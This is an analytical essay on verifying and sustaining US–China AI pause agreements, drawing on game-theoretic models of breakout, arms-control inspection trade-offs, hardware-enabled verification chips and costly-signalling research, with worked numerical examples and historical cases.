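If compute grows while capabilities stay frozen, the follower's catch-up time must fall. The dates are much less certain. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide his values for survival and control. He also set the risks of catastrophe, the price of monitoring and the leader's 12-month window for a breakout of its own, and assumed the growth rate of compute. The six-month gap and the initial catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Month 18.9 is therefore the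 result of a worked example rather than a forecast.

The model assumes that a follower wins a decisive advantage once it passes the paused leader. But in Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start of a 36-month pause gets ahead only temporarily. Even if the leader waits until the scheduled restart, it is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. The breakout is therefore worth its payoff of 3.2 only if the follower can use a temporary lead. If all that matters is building such AI first, the follower has little reason to cheat.

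The danger of AI also affects deterrence, though the main example doesn't show this. In the simulation behind the model, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a three-year joint pause reduces this to 2.3%. With a race this dangerous, the leader would at first rather let the follower get ahead than restart and join a race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat credible. At the same price of monitoring, an agreement is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

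Making the race much safer does not solve the problem. When Gan lowers the risk of a race to 28%, the leader's threat is believable from the first day, but the governments gain so little from cooperating that they will pay for monitoring only until month 0.1. Shared danger gives governments a reason to make an agreement, but too much danger may stop them from punishing a breach.

The model also omits the security risks of letting inspectors in, although it counts the resources that monitoring uses. It assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a government that starts cheating cannot stop. Governments in the model also cannot build up cooperation over several rounds, which Gan says could make agreement easier. The model assumes that a follower that breaks out runs its whole normal research programme in secret. A breakout confined to a small hidden stock of chips would take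 longer, giving the leader more time to find it.

### Plan A and the danger of open collapse

Gan sets out to test Plan A, a proposal that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. In *AI 2040*, the scenario that presents the plan, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen.

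In *A short summary of AI 2040*, the United States and China make the deal in 2029. Each declares its compute, and both temporarily stop training new models. They later resume under "Total Research Transparency", which requires companies to publish their algorithms but lets them keep the trained models secret. Capabilities then advance slowly, mainly through more compute. In 2035, when AI matches top human experts, the two countries pause frontier development for five years while safety research continues.

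A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example can last. The comparison is unfair to Plan A in one respect, because Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold each year. Under Plan A it grows only 1.3-fold to twofold a year between 2034 and 2040, so catch-up time would fall more slowly. But the plan also lets China learn the leading algorithms and nearly catch up in compute, and rivals that are nearly equal have less time to respond. Gan's model would need new inputs to show which effect is larger, but it does show that a verified pause could start out stable and become unstable before 2040.

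Plan A treats the deal collapsing in the open as a greater risk than a covert project, meaning AI development that a state conceals in breach of the agreement. It expects good verification to defeat covert projects, but it says treaties "can't last forever" in explaining why it does not recommend stopping AI development altogether. Its example is START, a series of American–Russian nuclear treaties that fell apart after thirty years. For the first ten years, it roughly estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades, and a 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the deal or is on course to do so. It considers a collapse slightly less harmful than a successful covert project, but not by enough to offset its much higher probability.

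Better inspection does little about open withdrawal, because the government that leaves isn't hiding anything. The risk depends on how quickly that government could then build superintelligence. This is Tom Davidson's central criticism of Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026). The plan holds back software but keeps adding chips, which he compares to dry tinder piled up near a fire.

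His estimate of the effect starts from the plan's figures, in which compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. It would therefore be 25 times faster after the first 100-fold increase and roughly 600 times faster after the second. A process that would have taken a year without the deal could take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. A defector could also use any published algorithms that the deal had banned as too dangerous.

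The largest of these numbers probably overstates the speed. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong replied that some experiments take a week however many chips are available. Making a year of progress in a day would require avoiding nearly all such delays. But Davidson's argument can still hold if the speed is much lower. An explosion that took a month would leave much less time than any of the windows in Gan's main example, and a government that feared one would be tempted to move first.

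The paper's main answer to this problem is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". Under this plan, America builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China builds its own in Canada. The chips also need regular encrypted messages from the rival to keep working. If the deal ends, American and Canadian forces move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys them to keep them out of American hands. In Mongolia, Chinese forces move to seize the American centres, and America destroys them. In principle, both countries then return to roughly the balance of compute they had before the deal.

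Davidson doubts that this would work, for three reasons. Detection might take days, by which time the explosion could be over or the cheat could have copied its best models elsewhere. Destruction might also be too slow, because the cheat could have disabled the shutdown system or sent troops to defend its data centres. He worries most that the wronged government might not go through with it. It would certainly lose its own data centres, and to prevent quick rebuilding both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by 2040 would make up most of the physical economy.

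This is the same question of credibility as in Gan's game, but here the punishment would do much more harm to the country imposing it. Gan's injured state only has to restart its research. China would have to accept a fall in its compute from more than half of America's to about a tenth, because the protected reserves reflect the balance before the deal. The scenario partly addresses this by having each country destroy its own centres to prevent their capture, which requires less resolve than wrecking its own economy to punish a rival. But this works only if the rival's forces move in quickly, and they might hesitate if leaders had changed or no longer feared AI as much.

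The power to destroy compute could also cause a collapse. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of the plan, points out that a country less dependent on AI chips might use this power to gain an economic advantage. It also objects that the plan has almost no procedure for deciding which AI development to allow. Two governments that both wanted to keep the deal could therefore quarrel over what it permitted.

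*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Davidson's criticism constructive, and part of the case for Plan A already depends on the points he disputes. *A short summary of AI 2040* reports that Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, argues that building more data centres is wise only if rapid scaling has large benefits and both verification and the destruction arrangement are reliable. If Davidson is right that the destruction arrangement is unreliable, the buildout does not meet Larsen's conditions.

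Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, freezing compute would also stop the response window from shrinking, provided capabilities stayed frozen too. The drawbacks are that better software is easier for covert projects to steal, and that systems are likely to be easier to oversee when they gain ability from extra compute rather than better software. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer overall. He would start with software because governments could add chips later if they had to, but would find it very hard to destroy data centres that their economies had come to depend on.

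## The view that adequate inspection would expose too much

In Gan's model, inspectors require resources but reveal no secrets. Coe and Vaynman instead treat the budget for inspection as trivial next to the cost of an arms race, and see the danger in what inspectors find out.

Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can relieve that fear by opening its bases and factories to enough inspection that the other side would notice any breach at once. Both would then save the cost of arming, whatever they thought of each other's motives. States refuse because inspection would also reveal the layout and weak points of their bases, even those with no banned weapons, and a rival that knows these may do better in a war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

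### The choice to be open or closed

In their game, state A watches and state B may arm. In each period, A either takes costly action, such as attacking or arming in response, or offers B a share of what they are disputing. B chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest secretly in arms. Investing for a period costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If B succeeds, both states know at once. If the attempt fails, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. When B is closed, A must rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Openness also improves A's prospects in a conflict, or at least does not harm them, and the reverse holds for B.

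Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, and A either tolerates this or responds with war or an arms race. Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix that B stays closed to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arming, since A already knows that B will arm.

Under a deal, B gives up arming and A makes more generous offers. The deal has to pass two tests. A must be likely enough to detect cheating that B does not try it (the transparency requirement). A must also not learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal (the security requirement). A deal without inspections avoids the second test, and it can work if

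δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

On the left side, S is the value the deal saves by avoiding conflict or arming, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward. B loses that reward if its arming succeeds and becomes obvious, or if it fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is what B expects to gain from one period of cheating. W is B's payoff once armed, V is its payoff if the deal collapses, and δ (delta) discounts the future.

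Suppose, using invented figures, that a period is a month, δ is 0.99 and everything in dispute is worth 100. A conflict now would give A 60 and B 30, and destroy the other 10. Once armed, B would get 70. Each month of secret work reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and has a 5% chance of success. A would choose conflict if there were no deal, so S is 10. The right-hand side is 0.99 × 0.05 × 40 − 0.2, or 1.78, and the left-hand side reaches that when τ is about 13.7%. If B kept cheating until it succeeded or got caught, A would catch it about 72% of the time.

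| Change to the example | Detection needed each month |
|---|---|
| No change | 13.7% |
| Arming brings B 50 instead of 70 | 3.1% |
| Each month's work has a 10% chance of success | 31.1% |
| Conflict destroys 20 instead of 10, and A bears the loss | 4.2% |

The second row shows why a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban. A few hidden weapons matter much less when the rival already has a hundred.

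If A's spies would detect only 5% of failed attempts, the deal in the original example needs inspectors. Suppose inspectors raise detection to 20%, but what they learn shifts 5 points of the conflict payoff from B to A. A now insists on at least 65, which leaves less to reward B with. The detection needed rises to 16.3%, so 20% is still enough. If the inspectors' knowledge shifts 10 points instead, A could get 70 from a conflict while B is open, and B could get the equivalent of 31.8 by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm. These payoffs total more than 100, so no deal can satisfy both sides, even with perfect detection. A deal becomes impossible once A's conflict payoff exceeds about 68.2.

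Coe and Vaynman find that if inspection were harmless, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempted B was to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect monitoring, A would see the cheating begin and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This is less certain for an AI pause, because A would also have stopped its own work. The appendix extends the results to two states that can both arm, but it assumes periods so short that neither can get far before the other can react. That assumption would not hold if one state could break out in less time than the other needed to restart a halted programme.

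### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American intelligence could not confirm the suspension from outside the country, and had missed much of Iraq's weapons work until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Only very intrusive inspections could have confirmed it. But Saddam lived in the palaces that inspectors most needed to search, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with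 Saddam's residences or security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war in 2003. That conclusion holds only if Washington wanted disarmament more than it wanted Saddam gone. They describe the American campaign against him as largely a means of ending the weapons programmes. But the coup plotting that made inspections so dangerous for him also suggests that proof of disarmament might not have been enough to prevent the war.

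The great powers had more success between the world wars, at least at sea. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and rivals had time to respond. The French thought it was hard to lay a keel "without the world knowing it". Small excesses in tonnage could escape notice but hardly mattered. The treaties restrained naval competition until the mid-1930s, when political changes led Germany and Japan to abandon them.

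Armies and air forces were harder to limit. Conscription could expand an army quickly, and a factory that made civil aircraft could soon make bombers. Inspection could have dealt with this, since Allied supervisors had checked Germany's disarmament after the war and both Britain and France thought the system worked. Britain still refused inspections of its own forces. The Admiralty knew that some stocks had fallen dangerously low, and accepted this only because other countries did not know. Inspections could also have damaged France's confidence in its ally, because they would have shown that Britain could not keep its promise to protect France against Germany.

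Coe and Vaynman mention that banning all motorised vehicles, including civilian ones, would have been a way around the problem. Spies might have been able to check such a ban, but it would have deprived every economy of cars and lorries. Spies might also be able to check a ban on all large AI data centres, but economies would lose the civilian uses of those centres.

A 1951 CIA report recognised that more thorough inspections would catch more Soviet concealment but also expose more American secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles, whose mobile launchers let them escape detection by satellites. Moscow refused, and American policymakers eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either. The two sides compromised on narrower inspections in the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. At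 one missile factory, a sensor would show whether each departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

Satellites allowed other agreements to work without inspectors. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the SALT I negotiations succeeded a few years later, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, instead credit the separation of military rockets from space rockets. American satellites could already find the main Soviet launch sites in 1962, but the same rockets and pads served both the space programme and the missile force. By the early 1970s, the military kept its missiles in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. Better satellites and this separation probably both helped. This suggests that governments could make AI easier to monitor by separating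 permitted work from forbidden work, as well as by watching more closely.

The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure includes all the arming that took place where the trade-off arose, but the trade-off may have caused much less of it. The evidence is also largely officials' objections to inspection, and officials who dislike an agreement can use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders came to suspect their generals of this, concluded that the military was mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and then accepted inspections.

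### When states accept the risk

The trade-off alone does not explain why governments accept intrusive inspections at some times and not at others. Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in a rival state can make the risk worth taking. A government that is confident its rival will comply can rely on an informal understanding, while one that is confident its rival will cheat signs nothing. A new leader or public unrest in the rival state can weaken either belief. The trusting government then adds a formal agreement with light monitoring as a hedge. The suspicious one may risk cooperating, but only with strong inspections.

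The INF treaty followed the second path. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel room and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers were trying to work out what Reagan's political troubles at home meant for them. The two sides signed the treaty that December. Doubt could make a government more willing to negotiate if it had been certain of its rival's hostility, even though earlier sections treated doubt as a cause of racing.

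Inspections can also end for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, let each side inspect the other's sites. The inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. In February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that Russia promised to observe the central limits but stopped taking part in verification. In its compliance report for 2024, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States judged that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number".

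Russia offered to observe New START's limits for another year without verification. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American response (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). In late September, the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have since agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*).

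New START is weak evidence for the trade-off, because both governments had accepted the exposure its inspections involved, but it shows that a political quarrel can end verification before the limits themselves expire. An AI agreement that needed on-site inspectors would face the same risk. It might also leave far less time to respond, since a nuclear power would need longer to gain much from a few extra warheads.

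### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on two features of a technology. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors must look. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors will see. They classify 24 weapon technologies of the modern era, some of which changed category over time.

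| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: fewest obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

They call the last combination a "dead zone". The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections could in principle have shown what each craft was for. But the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might reveal too much about military and civilian space systems.

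Nuclear technology is just as hard to sort into civilian and military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. States still accept inspections because nuclear plants are separate from most other military and economic activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not fear that inspecting a reactor would expose the country's defences.

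Vaynman and Volpe expect that AI will fall into the dead zone and that attempts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors may have to examine a system's inner workings to tell whether it has a military purpose, and the same algorithms may run in other weapons and products. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead. But a state can then respond only after the harm is done, which would be little use against a breakout.

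The forecast rests on few cases, since only five of their 29 technology episodes fall in the dead zone. One of those five, biotechnology, did produce a treaty, though it has serious verification problems. They also left out components such as microprocessors and technologies that only improve other weapons, because states may have had little reason to limit these. Much of AI seems to belong in that excluded group. Their theory gives reasons to expect trouble with AI, but none of the cases they studied is a close precedent for it.

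### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman accept this pessimism about AI in general but make an exception for superintelligence. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites could detect during construction. No economy or army would depend on superintelligence until the project succeeded. They therefore place it in the most favourable category, with long-range missiles, and suggest that states could protect their secrets by keeping military AI out of the data centres that train the largest models. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power required.

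The buildings would probably stand out, but a rival also needs to know what the chips inside are doing, because the same data centre could train a forbidden model or run commercial ones. An American official likewise said in 1967 that intelligence could often locate nuclear plants, but that "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection". If the agreed limit is only slightly above existing commercial models, permitted and forbidden training would look much alike. Finding sites that a state has not declared is a separate problem.

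The claim that superintelligence is separate from the economy has a similar weakness. The finished system does not exist yet, but the chips, algorithms and staff that would produce it already have other uses. Nuclear technology may be a closer comparison than missiles, because inspectors would have to go inside the facilities. Whether they could do so without exposing too much depends on how strictly a state kept its other AI work elsewhere.

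Katzke and Futerman also argue that states would accept more exposure because the benefits of an agreement are so large. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this argument. In the example above, doubling the destruction caused by conflict, to 20, lowers A's conflict payoff to 50. Inspectors' knowledge could then add about 18 points to that payoff before the deal became impossible, compared with about 8 in the original case.

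An AI inspector could still learn a great deal. The most damaging loss would be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with enough chips could run a stolen copy. British inspections of French tanks carried no similar risk of theft. Details of training methods would help a rival build its own system, and records of what the chips were running could reveal military uses. Inspectors might also learn how a data centre gets its power and where it is vulnerable, which would help a state planning sabotage. Plan A would remove part of the problem by publishing algorithms, but companies under the plan would still need to protect their weights.

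### Confirming compliance and little else

Some researchers hope that chips could do much of the inspecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure, check what the chip computes and issue signed statements about it. A company could prove that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing its actual size, or that a model passed a safety test without revealing its score. This could work even for a military data centre cut off from outside networks, if only a short statement of compliance left it. The idea resembles the sensor at the missile factory, which revealed the answer to one question and hid everything else.

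Each side would have to believe that the other had not built a secret weakness into the device. Rivals could design it together and make each other justify every choice. They could also put two security processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have it lock itself whenever their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie hope this duplication would raise the added cost only from about 5% to about 10%.

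Factories would need watching too. If someone sabotaged a thousand devices, inspectors who took apart one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the sabotaged ones. That is probably enough to deter a large fraud, but inspectors would miss a handful of altered devices about 99% of the time. Even a handful could matter, because a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

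The devices would also provide no information about chips that lacked them. A state could train a forbidden model on older chips, or report a shipment lost and send it to a hidden data centre. Governments would still have to track chips from the factory onwards and rely on their intelligence services to look for violations.

### Which agreement gives a defector the smallest lead

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways of using the devices. In a verification-based agreement, chips report their activity but don't block any of it, and governments respond to violations themselves. In a ruleset-based agreement, chips block forbidden work, and governments can change the rules only jointly.

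Locked chips may give a successful cheat a larger lead than verification would. A state that secretly learned to unlock its own chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Under a verification-based agreement, the rival could start racing as soon as it detected the violation. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the verification-based agreement to be more stable, provided that verification addresses the dangers that prompted it.

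They estimate how large a lead an agreement could tolerate. Let w be the value of winning a race compared with joint restraint, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and a the chance that the first to defect wins. If losing the race is worth nothing, defection does not pay as long as

w(1 − d)a < 1.

With their figures of w = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement holds if the first defector has less than about a 74% chance of winning. Fast detection could plausibly keep the defector's chance below that level, since a defector whose rival responded immediately would have only slightly better than even odds.

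The result depends heavily on w, the value of winning relative to joint restraint. If winning is worth twice as much as joint restraint, the limit falls to 56%. If it is worth three times as much, the limit falls to 37%, and even instant detection would not help, because the first defector would presumably have at least an even chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie note that w might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount. They chose 1.5 because they expect states to care less about further gains than about keeping what they have. They also treat defeat by a rival as equal to extinction, and acknowledge that a more realistic value for defeat could make defection more tempting.

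A ruleset would be better than verification if a state could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, before any rival could respond. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find that scenario plausible. Verification also leaves large stocks of unrestricted chips, which both sides could use for dangerous work as soon as the agreement collapsed. Davidson's objection to Plan A is similar.

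### What nobody has built yet

Aarne and Petrie are describing a proposal, though companies are already developing some of its features commercially. The two researchers think governments could scale up a basic version fairly quickly. But commercial security chips face weaker attackers than a hostile state, and their makers often compromise on security to release products sooner. The enclosure is particularly difficult because engineers can't prove that a physical barrier is secure, as they sometimes can with software. Rivals may have to design a new enclosure together, and then create an international body to oversee its production.

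The statements themselves also need more research. A chip can count computations fairly easily, but recognising a dangerous model is much harder. Fully private verification would require automated safety tests that a developer could not fool. Until such tests exist, people might have to question a model directly, which could show how it behaves without exposing its design. Misuse is harder still to recognise, because a chip cannot detect whether the user of a program that finds security flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. For autonomous weapons, Aarne and Petrie call their ideas speculative, since an army might replace the restricted chip in wartime.

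Inspectors would probably need to visit even finished devices occasionally, because a state with years to work on them might defeat the enclosure. They would look for signs of tampering rather than read code or weights, so they could learn much less. But they would still enter a rival's most important data centres, and a government that feared sabotage might refuse to let them in.

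## The view that restraint can be shown by costly signals

A government that refuses to admit inspectors can still reveal something about its aims through what it gives up. On this view, some sacrifices would set back a state bent on racing much more than a state that wants a joint pause. A rival that sees such a sacrifice can become more confident about the other side's motives, which inspection alone cannot reveal. But a state determined to race may make the same sacrifice while it waits for a better moment, so the view depends on finding sacrifices that such a state would not make.

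### Trust in two rounds

The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) shows in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other with costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a two-round version of Kydd's model and test it in a laboratory. In each round, two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A benign state has the payoffs of a trust dilemma, while a hostile one has those of a prisoner's dilemma.

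| Outcome for a state | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (C) | 2 | 1 |
| It alone defects (T) | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect (R) | 0 | 0 |
| It alone cooperates (S) | −1 | −1 |

Each state knows its own type and believes the other is benign with probability t. The table gives the payoffs for the second round. The first-round payoffs are α (alpha) times as large, and both states see what happened in the first round before they choose again.

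In a single round, a benign state would cooperate only if t was at least one half. Suppose t is one third and both rounds matter equally, so α is 1. A benign state that cooperates in the first round has a one-in-three chance of meeting another benign state and earning 2 in each round. Otherwise it loses 1, learns that its partner is hostile and protects itself in the second round. Its average total over the two rounds is 0.67. If it defected in the first round, it could gain 1 from a benign partner, but that partner would take it for a hostile state and stop cooperating, so its average total would be 0.33.

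A hostile state does better by defecting at once, which gets it 2 from a benign partner and an average of 0.67 across both types of partner. If it posed as benign in the first round, it would get 1 and then 2 from a benign partner but lose 1 to a hostile one, for an average of 0.33. The first round therefore reveals each state's type, even though the states began with too little trust to cooperate if there were only one round.

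The first round has to be the right size. With these payoffs, and t below one half, it exposes the types only if

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

If the stakes are lower, a hostile state prefers to fake cooperation and wait until the second round to betray the other side. If they are higher, a benign state does not dare to cooperate.

| Chance that the other state is benign | Lowest first-round stakes that work | Highest first-round stakes that work |
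|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Kydd concludes that benign states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The table supports this, since the range never disappears, but it becomes very narrow. Two states that each see a 5% chance that the other is benign would need a first step worth between 10% and 11% of what is at stake later. They would have to choose a step in that range without knowing exactly how the other values either round.

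Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, doubt that governments can find such a step. Yoder and Haynes ran the game with 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, and varied the initial trust and the first-round stakes. As Kydd predicted, cooperation was a better sign that a player was benign when the stakes were higher. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, but nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round after medium first-round stakes.

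However, the players cooperated much less than the model predicts. When they had a one-in-three chance of meeting a benign partner, 60–80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even when the stakes in the first had been middling. This was an easy test for the theory, because the players knew the payoffs and the odds and saw every move, while governments would know much less.

The model also applies only if a benign state could survive losing the first round. For AI, the first round might be a short pause or a modest limit that both sides could observe before agreeing to a stricter one. If a rival could use the first pause to gain a decisive lead, there would be no second round.

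### Four kinds of cost

States can also attach a cost to a message. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts these costs by when the sender pays them and whether they depend on its later conduct. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country to show that it will defend that ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. A leader who makes a public promise ties their own hands, because breaking it would damage their reputation. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost. A government pays for them in advance, but recovers part of the expense if it carries out its threat to fight, because fewer of its people die.

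Quek tested the four kinds of costly signal on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The threat carried one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
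|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made a threat more believable only when the sender could recover it. For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 worked no better than no cost. Quek concludes that every kind can work when the cost is high, but the evidence for instalment costs is weak. The rise from 4.00 to 4.35 could easily be chance (p = 0.147), and only the comparison with a cost of 2 was statistically significant.

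The wording of the questions also had a large effect on the ratings. Average ratings for the threats in the first column ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, even though none of these threats cost anything. A threat with a reducible cost of 2 was rated less believable than the threat with no cost in the tied-hands version. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that higher costs can make threats more believable than that one kind of cost works best.

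Politicians may react in a similar way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* that both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of the Israeli parliament judged a state's resolve. But these studies concern threats, where a state wants to seem willing to fight. A state that offers reassurance has to convince its rival that it will pass up an opportunity.

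### A promise not to use an advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the four kinds of cost to reassurance about AI. They ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if the technology gave it a decisive advantage. They want to stop a frightened rival from starting a war before the United States gains that advantage. They call this policy "restraint", but a government could follow it while building AI as fast as possible, whereas a joint pause is a promise not to build the advantage.

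The two promises are still connected. A government that believed the winner would leave it alone would have less to fear from holding back, so it would need less trust in the other side to agree to a joint pause.

Patell and Guest's model shows that such a promise is hard to believe because an aggressive state gains more from being trusted than a restrained one does. In the model, a restrained state gains nothing from exploiting a decisive advantage. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aggressive state gains 20 from doing so, and that for the United States, whichever type it is, a preventive war is worth −5 and peace without exploitation is worth 0. The rival's trust is then worth 5 to a restrained state, which avoids the war, and 25 to an aggressive state, which avoids the war and also gains the 20.

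Suppose the United States tries to prove its good intentions by accepting a sunk cost. A restrained state would accept a cost of up to 5, and an aggressive one up to 25. If the cost is 4, both would accept it, so the rival learns nothing. If it is 10, only the aggressive state would accept it. If it is above 25, neither would. So no sunk cost can show that the United States is restrained, and instalment costs fail for the same reason.

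This result is compatible with Kydd's because the signals differ. Both types lose the same amount from a sunk cost, and the aggressive state has more to gain from being trusted. In Kydd's first round, the signal is the decision not to exploit a partner, and only a hostile state would have profited from exploiting it. To show restraint, the sender therefore has to give up something that a hostile state would want more than a benign one would, and a sunk cost alone does not meet that condition.

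A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise can protect the rival. A restrained state never expects to incur it. If the penalty is above 20, an aggressive state would lose by exploiting its advantage, so it keeps the promise too. The rival is then safe from both types, but it does not learn which one it faces, because both agree to the penalty.

The appendices show that to reveal a state's type, the penalty would have to be at least 25, so that an aggressive state would do no better by accepting it and then breaking its word than by fighting at once. The aggressive state would also have to be so averse to leaving its advantage unused that it preferred an early war, perhaps because it expected its rival to catch up. Otherwise it would accept the penalty and behave well, so in this model a penalty usually removes the need for trust without creating it.

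### Larger prizes and new leaders

The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh the gain at the time the state is tempted to break it. By then, AI may have made the state so rich and powerful that the original penalty is trivial. This is the same problem as Powell's shift in power, applied to keeping promises. If the gain grew from 20 to 200, a penalty of 25 would no longer deter the state. Reputation may not help much either. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments would have little power over a state that dominated them.

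Kydd's model has the same weakness. If the future prize is a hundred times larger than anything a state can give up today, α is 0.01. A hostile state would then fake cooperation unless it thought the chance of meeting a benign partner was below 0.5%.

The other obstacle that Patell and Guest identify is that leaders, or their aims, may change. In an appendix, they calculate that a rival should refrain from attacking only if

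p ≤ c/V,

where p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c is what a war would cost the rival, and V is what the rival would lose if the dominant state exploited its advantage. If c is 5 and V is 100, the rival can tolerate a chance of at most 5%.

However, they apply this formula to a case in which the penalty is already large enough to deter an aggressive state, so it should also deter a state that becomes aggressive later. The formula matters when new leaders want dominance so much that the penalty doesn't deter them, or when they can cancel the penalty. That still leaves much to worry about, because governments can usually repeal their own rules.

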